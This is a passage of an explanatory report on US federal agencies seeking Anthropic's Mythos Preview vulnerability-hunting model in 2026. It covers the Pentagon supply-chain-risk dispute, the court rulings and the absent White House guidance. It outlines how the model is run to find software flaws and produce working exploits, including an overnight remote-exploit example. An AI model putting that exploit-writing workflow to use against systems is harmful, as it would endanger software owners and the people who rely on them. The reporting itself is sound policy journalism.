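# Federal agencies' requests for Anthropic's Mythos and for White House guidance on using it, June 2026

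## Mythos, the offices involved and the blocked ban on Anthropic

Claude Mythos Preview is an AI model that finds security flaws in software and works out how an attacker could use them. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced it on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to organisations it had picked. By early June, technology chiefs at several US federal agencies wanted it for their own networks and were complaining that the White House had not let them use it or told them how to.

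In February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal court in California blocked that order in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a separate Pentagon measure in place. A civilian agency and a branch of the Pentagon could therefore request the same model in the same week and face quite different legal restrictions.

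### How a defender uses the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model. Its skill at breaking into computers came with broader gains in coding and reasoning; Anthropic did not train it specially for this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use the model to look for security flaws. They load a program and its source code into a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection, and give the model a short instruction to look for a flaw. The model reads the code for places where a flaw might exist and runs the program to check each one, adding debugging tools as needed. It then either reports that it found no flaw or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration of the attack.

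To cover a large program, the researchers first have the model score each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that takes in raw data from the internet or checks who a user is might get a 5. The researchers then run many copies of the model at once, each on a different file, starting with the highest scores. Afterwards, a fresh copy reviews the bug reports and removes those that are real but trivial.

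Anthropic then sends the most serious reports to professional security reviewers, who confirm each flaw before anyone contacts the maintainers, the people who look after the program's code. The maintainers write and release a patch to fix it. Anthropic also expected defenders to use the model on compiled programs, without the source code, and for penetration testing, in which an organisation stages an attack on its own systems. These uses would suit an agency running commercial software whose source code it has never seen.

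Human review and patching are by far the slowest steps. In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (about 91%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (about 62%) as high or critical. Anthropic had by then reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. An agency that got the model would therefore have needed people to check its findings and a rule for handling flaws in software that much of the government also uses.

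The evidence that Mythos Preview outperforms earlier models is stronger for exploiting software flaws than for finding them. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When they reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, also found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The research group Epoch AI was more cautious about the model's advantage in finding flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if anyone had spent as much money looking, and Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use.

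Anthropic itself said in May that models already on general sale could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. An agency without Mythos Preview could therefore still look for flaws with another capable model, if it had access to one.

### Why Anthropic restricted it, and who got in

A model that can write demonstration attacks for defenders can also write them for criminals. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview overnight for a way to take over a program remotely and found a complete working attack in the morning, according to Carlini and colleagues. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards to control the most dangerous capabilities. In late May, Anthropic still had no safeguards it considered strong enough, and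 it said no other developer did either.

Anthropic's stopgap was Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations early access to Mythos so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The named partners include no government agency, though Anthropic said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

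On June 2 Anthropic added approximately 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* also reported roughly 150 new partners, and Reuters's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) gave the resulting total. Accounts that mention only "150 organizations" can be misread as giving the new total.

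Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations came from more than 15 countries and added the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. Many were vendors whose code other organisations, including governments, rely on.

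Federal agencies are an odd fit for such a scheme because they mostly run software that others wrote. Anthropic had said in May that it would work with the US and allied governments to bring in more partners, but neither announcement explained how an agency could apply. That was still the case on June 9, when the company launched Mythos 5, a successor for vetted users, and Fable 5, a public model with safeguards.

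### Who decides what an agency may use

Several offices have a say, and their powers overlap. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets technology policy for agencies. When agencies asked about Mythos in April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, replied by email without promising anything, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'*. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), also part of the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was calling meetings that month to prepare for Mythos and similar models from other companies.

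Below them, each department or agency has its own chief information officer (CIO), who is responsible for its computer systems. An agency CIO can cut off a product within hours, as many did with Claude in February, but adding one takes longer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, and the Pentagon had cleared Claude in June 2025 for sensitive but unclassified work under FedRAMP, the federal program for checking the security of cloud services. GSA also offered Anthropic's models to other agencies through a shared platform called USAi.

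The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian networks. Anthropic briefed CISA staff on the model before its launch, a company official told Bloomberg News for *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. Under federal law, as published on govinfo, Homeland Security administers information security across agencies in consultation with OMB's director, who sets the underlying policy.

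CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive, which the CIO Council's *Handbook Other IT Authorities* defines as a compulsory direction to an agency to protect federal information from a known or reasonably suspected threat. Such a directive can set deadlines for agencies to repair a flaw, but it does not provide them with a commercial AI model for finding flaws.

It does not reach the military either. CISA's *BOD 19-02*, an earlier directive on repairing internet-facing systems, exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In June 2026, a CISA official told AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics, that the agency could only encourage military organisations to follow along. The Pentagon's own CIO issues instructions to its components, including the National Security Agency (NSA).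 The NSA is both an intelligence agency and part of the Defense Department, so a Pentagon dispute with a supplier involves it too.

### The contract dispute

The dispute with Anthropic began over terms of use. American intelligence and defence agencies had worked with Claude since November 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a relationship that was friendly for a long time. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, the terms for Claude Gov prohibited its use for mass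 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it feared that Claude would collect far more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible.

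The Pentagon argued on principle that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. According to Axios, in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, the department also found the company's definitions of surveillance and autonomous weapons too vague to work under. The terms it wanted from Anthropic were ones it planned to require of every AI supplier, because on January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

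On February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic had not agreed by then, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

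### The president's order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". News reports, including Nextgov/FCW's, often described this as an order to remove Anthropic's tools within six months, but most civilian agencies were told to stop immediately and took that literally.

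GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and someone at the State Department passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude on February 28, and within the week the Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security and parts of Commerce had cut it off or suspended it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour that August, lists these actions.

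A little over an hour after the president's post, Hegseth published his own, directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbidding any company doing business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 4 Anthropic received two letters dated March 3, each making a designation under a different statute. One letter cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns national security systems, and the other cited section 4713 of title 41, a law on federal purchasing. On March 5 the Pentagon's CIO told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by about September 1.

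Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He complained that the company had used the talks for its own publicity and had claimed an approval role in operations, referring to its offer in December to consider exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon telephoned to ask. He also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in one operation.

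Part of the Pentagon's case deserves sympathy, since no commander wants to call a software company for permission halfway through a mission. But the natural remedy was to buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. The claim that Anthropic could access a working military system was weaker. The company submitted evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and Michael did not dispute this. On March 4, after the designation had been signed, he was still emailing Amodei about contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

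### The California ruling

Anthropic sued on March 9 and had to file in two courts. A 2018 supply-chain security law sends challenges to section 4713 designations directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The challenges to the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

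The government's lawyers told Lin that the designation was a response to Anthropic's attempt to restrict the military and had nothing to do with the company's public criticism. They added that Anthropic could in theory update Claude in a way that endangered national security, as Michigan Public reported in *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Lin was not persuaded, and on March 26 she blocked all three measures for the duration of the case. Her findings were provisional, because a preliminary injunction is based on what a court thinks is likely.

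She held that the president's order probably violated the First Amendment, because it punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government, and the Fifth Amendment, because it shut the company out of federal work without notice or a chance to reply. She made the same findings about Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. She also found that these two Pentagon actions probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, and applied that statute's term "arbitrary and capricious" only to them.

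An agency decision fails that test if, for instance, the agency's explanation contradicts its own evidence or leaves out an important part of the problem. Lin found many examples of both. Congress had defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which suggests secret tampering rather than open argument over a contract. The law required the Pentagon to consider milder measures, and nothing in its files showed that it had. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it had used one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. The supporting documents were all dated March 2 and 3, days after Hegseth had announced the decision.

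At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said he didn't know.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's three-page *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) bars the agencies Anthropic had sued from carrying out the president's order or keeping any instruction based on it. It places the same restrictions on the Pentagon for Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon does not have to use Claude, and any agency may still do whatever it could lawfully have done on February 27, before the posts. Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask for an emergency stay. The government appealed without asking for one, and the injunction took effect on April 2, as the law firm Jones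 Walker noted.

### What the appeals court left in force

The case before the D.C. Circuit concerned only the section 4713 designation. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief that section 4713 was a separate legal authority from the one Lin had dealt with. The company asked the court to suspend the designation during the case, and on April 8 three judges refused. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted their order in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

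The appeals judges expressly declined to decide who was right on the law, so the two rulings do not contradict each other, though they differ in spirit. The judges instead weighed the harms to each side. They saw a limited risk to Anthropic, that one company would lose money, whereas suspending the designation would have put a court in charge of how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war. They accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they put the case on a fast schedule.

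At the argument on May 19, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, based the case largely on whether Anthropic could be trusted. She spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from the company, according to Axios in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao seemed receptive, and both emphasized that the model was unpredictable and opaque, as all large AI models are. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court had not ruled when the agencies' complaints about Mythos surfaced in June.

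### What was lawful in early June

Pentagon components could not do new business with Anthropic because the section 4713 designation barred the company from supplying the department. Contractors also could not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, though they could still use Claude for other customers. Lin's injunction had removed the second designation, but these restrictions remained. Even if Anthropic had won in every court, the Pentagon could still have chosen another supplier.

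Whether agencies could use Anthropic's models was less clear than whether they could buy them. The Pentagon was still phasing out the copies of Claude it already had. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the California court, the NSA was deploying Mythos in April. Anthropic said it was charging national security customers nothing for its work on securing critical software. The April order does not settle whether a free trial counts as procurement. The judges had asked both sides to explain which purchasing actions, if any, the Pentagon had taken against the company.

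Civilian agencies had far more freedom. Lin's injunction named 17 agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury, State, Energy, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, GSA and Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The civilian agencies among these could lawfully use Anthropic's products, buy more of them, or turn them down for ordinary reasons such as price or security, but not because the president had told them to on February 27.

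The Justice Department was not among the 17 agencies listed. Read strictly, the injunction did not stop an unlisted agency from following the president's order on its own. Axios reported in April that Anthropic could do business with the whole government outside the Pentagon while the case continued, without distinguishing between listed and unlisted agencies.

Lin also declined to bind the Executive Office of the President, which includes OMB and ONCD, because she had seen no evidence that it had done anything to carry out the ban. She warned only that it must not help the named agencies get around her order. No court order therefore required the offices that agency CIOs looked to for an answer on Mythos to give one, and in April OMB's spokesperson had said the office had no policy process under way on the question. Even an agency with the legal right to use the model still needed Anthropic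 to give it access.

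## April and May: which agencies sought Mythos and what they were told

Reports from April name only one civilian department, the Treasury, as having asked for Mythos Preview. Other agencies probably wanted it too. Agencies were asking OMB whether they could use the model, and one administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, but did not list them. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, already had Mythos Preview by then.

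### Who asked and who already had the model

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to a meeting in Washington. They urged the bankers to use Mythos on their own systems, Bloomberg News reported. A week later the Treasury was itself seeking access so that it could look for vulnerabilities, according to Semafor. A Bloomberg summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites cited a single source as saying that the Treasury's CIO, Sam Corcos, aimed to have the model "as soon as this week" and had told his cybersecurity team to prepare for AI threats. Later in April the Treasury was still negotiating, and no deal had been reported by the end of May.

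Anthropic had briefed CISA staff before the launch, but the agency was not among the more than 40 organisations with access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* on CISA, which relies on two unnamed sources. CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026) also put CISA among the agencies without access at the end of April.

It is unclear whether CISA had asked for Mythos. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, but Axios could not establish whether this turmoil had slowed it down. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that CISA got the model only in June. For about two months, then, the agency that orders civilian departments to fix security flaws could not test a model that was finding thousands of possible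 ones.

A few days after the White House received Anthropic's chief executive on April 17, Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA reported that the agency was using Mythos, which two sources confirmed. One source said that other parts of the Pentagon were using the model too, and one said that the NSA was among the participants Anthropic had not named. Axios did not know what the agency was doing with Mythos, though most organisations with access were scanning their own systems. Officials later told Bloomberg that the NSA was testing it on Microsoft software and liked its speed, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. They did not say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about them.

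The best evidence of wider use at the Pentagon comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum against Anthropic. In early May he told reporters that the government was in a "testing and evaluation period" with Mythos, according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026). On May 12 he said that the Pentagon was deploying the model to find and patch flaws across the government while still removing Anthropic's other products, Mike Stone of Reuters reported. Michael added that Anthropic's lead was temporary, because OpenAI, xAI and Google would soon have models of their own.

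To explain why the Pentagon was using a tool from a company it had called a security risk, Michael said Mythos was "a different product in some ways" and probably different from the company itself. This is hard to reconcile with his memorandum's warning that Anthropic might tamper with its models, since Mythos is one of them. A better argument would have been that defenders can check each flaw Mythos reports before acting on it, while a commander using Claude during an operation may have no time to check anything.

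Politico reported on April 14 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, was testing Mythos's hacking ability. Reuters relayed the story in *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (Rajan, 2026) but could not immediately confirm it. Judge Lin's injunction covered the Commerce Department, so the president's order no longer blocked CAISI's testing, and "skirt" is the wrong word for it.

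Testing new models is also CAISI's job. A spokesperson said in early May that its partnership with Anthropic, which began in 2024, was "ongoing" under an updated agreement, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But testing how well a model can hack is different from using it to protect the Commerce Department's own networks, and nothing in these reports suggests that the department's CIO could use Mythos for that purpose.

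No report documents a request from the Energy Department, although it is responsible for safeguarding the electric grid. The only evidence of its interest is speculation by an administration official, who told Axios that anyone at Energy would be worried about Chinese attacks on the grid and would therefore want Anthropic. The department had a partnership with Anthropic that could affect work at all 17 national laboratories, but it was for research on energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity.

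| Agency | Standing | What it asked for | Access by the end of May | Date of reports | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Asked | Access to look for flaws in its own software | None known; still negotiating in late April | April 14 to late April | Fair: Bloomberg News, Semafor and Axios agree, largely on unnamed sources |
| NSA | Had access | No public request | Yes | From mid-April | Good: two unnamed sources for Axios, then officials whom eWeek cites through Bloomberg |
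| Other Pentagon offices | Had access | No public request | Yes, though Michael did not say which offices | Early May and May 12 | Strong: Michael on the record, in Defense One and Stone |
| CAISI (Commerce) | Had access for testing | No public request; testing models is its job | Probably | April 14 | Fair: Politico's report, which Rajan relayed and Reuters could not confirm |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Briefed by Anthropic | No documented request | No | Late April | Good: two unnamed sources for Axios; CyberScoop agrees |
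| State and Justice | Received OMB's email | No documented request | None known | April 14 | Good for the email, which Bloomberg News saw; silent on any request |
| Energy | No documented part | No documented request | None known | April 16 | Weak: one unnamed official's remark to Axios |

### The email of April 14 and OMB's denial

On April 14, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal CIO, emailed technology and cybersecurity chiefs at Cabinet departments with the subject line "Mythos Model Access". The recipients included officials at Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, and at several other agencies, according to Bloomberg News.

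A department's presence on that list is weak evidence that it wanted the model, since the Pentagon was on it while phasing Anthropic out. Some recipients had been in touch, because Barbaccia thanked "everyone who has reached out", but he did not name them.

He told them that OMB was working with AI companies, other industry partners and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He said they could expect more information from OMB and ONCD "in the coming weeks". He did not promise access, set a date, describe how agencies might use the model or explain how it would be modified. The changes could have been anything from tighter limits on writing attack code to a separate copy on government servers.

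Bloomberg's April 16 story presented the email as preparation for giving major agencies a version of Mythos. The next day, an OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that there were no policy changes and no OMB policy process on the issue. "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies," the spokesperson said.

Both accounts can be literally true. Barbaccia had granted nothing, and OMB may not count talks with AI companies about safeguards as a policy process. ONCD may also have been doing the work, since Barbaccia said later in the month that it was coordinating the government's approach. But the denial left agency CIOs with a practical problem, because Barbaccia had told them on Tuesday to wait for news from OMB and ONCD, and by Friday OMB was saying that it had no such process.

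That Friday, a White House official said any new technology that the government might use would also need a technical period for evaluation, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026). The official did not say how long this period would last or which office would run it.

Barbaccia spoke publicly about Mythos at a technology forum on April 28. He told CyberScoop that he knew the model only from evaluations and benchmark tests, and that "the jury is still out" on how it would perform against a real network with alarms and human defenders. He thought it would make a novice attacker more efficient. The CIO Council, where agency CIOs coordinate, was still in the early stages of working out what the model meant for them.

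His doubt about defended networks concerns how dangerous the model would be to the government. It matters much less to an agency that wants to scan its own code, because no defender is trying to stop the scan. He also said, more usefully for such an agency, that a flaw an attacker can exploit only for four nanoseconds while a computer starts up may not be worth repairing, and that an organisation has to decide which of its systems are the "crown jewels". That choice is more pressing when a model reports flaws faster than people can repair them, and agencies would have needed some guidance on how to make it.

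Barbaccia also said no federal agency had yet deployed Mythos, which conflicts with the reports about the NSA. He may have meant the civilian agencies he deals with, or not have counted testing as deployment. If he meant the whole government, he was probably wrong, given what Michael said on the record two weeks later.

Agencies still had not received the promised news eight weeks after the email. On June 10, Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) described technology chiefs who had no clear White House direction on how to get or use the model.

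### The meeting of April 17

On the day of OMB's denial, Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Bessent. A Trump adviser told Axios that everyone was complaining and that, because of "all this drama", the matter had gone up to Wiles, who would hear Amodei out and start planning a way forward. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both sides were trying to separate the Pentagon dispute from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. The expected next step was to work out how other departments would engage with Mythos Preview.

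Bessent had an interest because his department, the Treasury, wanted the model and worries about attacks on banks. A person familiar with his thinking said he wanted to make sure everyone was "on the same page". Before the meeting, two sources had told Axios that a deal to give the Treasury and other agencies access could come soon.

Afterwards the White House called it a "productive and constructive" "introductory meeting" and said the participants had discussed protocols for handling the challenges of scaling the technology. Anthropic also called it productive and listed cybersecurity, America's lead in AI, and AI safety as shared priorities. Neither side announced any access, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) described the administration as seeking wider access to the model, a marked change from the February order to stop using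 all Anthropic products.

Some officials disliked the change. One accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said the company was successfully using Mythos to find friends in the government. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar and a frequent critic of Anthropic, was more willing to believe the company this time. He said on a podcast that its warnings about hacking were "more on the real side", since a model that gets better at writing code should also get better at finding bugs.

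Around the end of April, the White House also told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give roughly 70 more companies access to the model, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The reported reasons were security and a shortage of computing power. In a shortage, each new company would have competed with agencies for computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that there was one, telling Axios for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint", and said the company was discussing additional participants with the government. Anthropic's June 2 expansion was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed.

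### The drafts of April and May

On April 29, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain risk designation and bring in new Anthropic models, including Mythos. The guidance could become part of a wider executive action on the government's use of AI. One source described the plan to Axios as a way to "save face and bring em back in". That week the White House was gathering companies from several sectors for "table reads" to go through possible wording and discuss how best to deploy Mythos.

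The California injunction had left the civilian agencies it covered with little legal need for such guidance. But they still lacked a sign that the White House would not punish them for using Anthropic, which the guidance would have provided.

Axios also reported that the new wording could walk back an OMB directive against using Anthropic. This is puzzling because in March Judge Lin had seen no evidence that OMB had helped carry out the ban. If OMB had told agencies to avoid the company, they had another reason to wait until OMB said otherwise.

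It was unclear whether the plan would settle the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still use Claude, but under older terms of service that both sides found too restrictive, and it was not getting the latest updates. A day after the Axios story, Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026) described another draft, a memorandum that would urge national security agencies to use several AI suppliers to avoid depending on one.

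In May, the Pentagon and other parts of the administration were exchanging draft wording on the use of technology the government buys. Two sources told Nextgov/FCW that it would establish that the government, and not the supplier alone, decides which uses are lawful and appropriate. Government Executive ran the story as *White House weighs reining in contractors' control over how agencies use AI* (2026). Other passages of the draft dealt with the security threats from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was unclear whether the wording on suppliers was part of a planned executive order or separate from it.

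The April and May drafts could have worked together, with the first letting agencies do business with Anthropic again and the second setting the government's terms. But Anthropic had given up its Pentagon business in February rather than accept terms of that kind. A civilian agency that only wanted to scan its software had no dispute with the company over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a government-wide rule on suppliers could have drawn the agency into the Pentagon's dispute.

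Neither draft had become policy by the end of May. White House officials would not confirm that the drafts existed. They called talk of them "pure speculation" and said any announcement would come from the president. On May 4 the White House was still considering ways for agencies to get around the ban, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

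Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that infighting had stalled the executive action by May 13. One industry source thought the administration might wait until after the president's trip to Beijing. Officials had also had to walk back a comparison by Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, between safety reviews for AI models and the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals.

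On May 21 the White House cancelled the signing of an AI order hours before the ceremony, and President Trump said he "didn't like aspects of it". The order was mainly about companies sharing new models with the government before release. Trump signed a reduced version on June 2. The complaints of June 10 are good evidence that the April guidance had not reached agencies by then. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were pressing for the tools while the White House was still silent. The May wording on suppliers had not appeared in any published order or memorandum by the end of that month.

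### Anthropic's briefings for agency CIOs

While the drafts were circulating, Anthropic held sessions for agency CIOs on May 7 and 8, several people familiar with them told Nextgov/FCW. The sessions covered various topics but focused on defending systems against attackers equipped with models like Mythos Preview. The sources did not describe any offer of access. Anthropic executives also briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, and staff on at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings in April.

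The briefings probably made the CIOs more frustrated. Anthropic had told them how a model like Mythos could threaten their networks, but most still had no way to run it on those networks before an attacker used something similar.

On May 7, CISA published a guide to AI agents, written with cybersecurity agencies from other countries. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026), it recommended that organisations start with low-risk systems, avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical infrastructure, and fit them into existing security rules. This was sensible advice for AI agents in general but awkward for a tool like Mythos, which an agency would most want to use on its most important systems. The guide's main recommendations also did not cover who in the government could have the model or what they should do with the flaws it found.

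### The NSA agreement

The NSA got much clearer permission. US officials told the New York Times that Wiles had authorised the agency to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the designation, in a report the Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted on May 23 as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract that would let the agency keep its access to the company's products.

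The contract does not include the "any lawful use" language that the Pentagon had demanded. It contains an exception meant to keep the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to serve as a template for agreements with other companies. The officials did not describe any term about autonomous weapons, Anthropic's other limit, or say when the two sides would sign.

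A chip shortage helps explain why the NSA was treated as a special case. Intelligence agencies run AI on classified networks cut off from the public internet, and those networks had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed those chips, while Mythos could also run on the previous generation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA either, so switching would have required a new agreement as well as new hardware. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly to make more of the chips available, but Congress still had to approve the money, and data centres for classified work take time to build. Civilian agencies that work mostly on ordinary networks could not make the same case for an exception.

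Intelligence officials were comfortable with the limit on Americans' data because the law already bars the NSA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what it may collect on Americans abroad. White House officials did not think intelligence agencies needed the "any lawful use" clause, which the Pentagon had just obtained from several other AI companies for its classified networks.

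The agreement is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's January order on contract terms, the designation, and the May wording that would have denied suppliers a say in how the government uses their products. The officials did not explain how a new contract would be possible despite the order and the designation. The administration may have objected less to written limits than to a company setting limits the government had not already accepted. On surveillance of Americans, the NSA could say that it was only agreeing to obey the law.

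All of these terms come from unnamed officials. Anthropic declined to comment because the work was classified, and the NSA also declined. White House spokesperson Steven Cheung complained about "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not address the contract. Later reporting suggests the cooperation continued and grew closer. By June 8, Anthropic engineers were reportedly working directly with NSA officials, showing them how to use Mythos in offensive operations and building custom applications for them (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*).

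## June 10 and 11: what the technology chiefs complained of

The civilian agencies' complaints reached the press on June 10, when Nextgov/FCW, a news site that covers federal technology, published an article by Alexandra Kelley and David DiMolfetta. Five people familiar with the matter told the reporters that many federal technology leaders were complaining in private that ONCD had not told them enough about its plans to get Mythos, use it and scan agency networks with it.

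Defense One, a sister site that covers the military, ran the article on June 11 under a new headline, "Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House". The original headline had stressed the lack of guidance and didn't mention that agencies wanted the model. The text is otherwise nearly identical, but Defense One added a line under the headline describing the White House as "slapped down for its attempt to ban Anthropic products". In an editor's note, it also recounted the actions of Hegseth and President Trump in February and said that a judge had since ruled them "arbitrary and capricious".

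The note is wrong about the president, because Judge Lin applied that phrase only to the Pentagon's two measures. "Slapped down" describes the position of civilian agencies fairly well, but not the Pentagon's, because the other Pentagon designation is still in force.

### No access, or no instructions

Kelley and DiMolfetta report that some CIOs complained that they had no direction on how they would use Mythos to scan for flaws, while others were more concerned with why they had no access to it.

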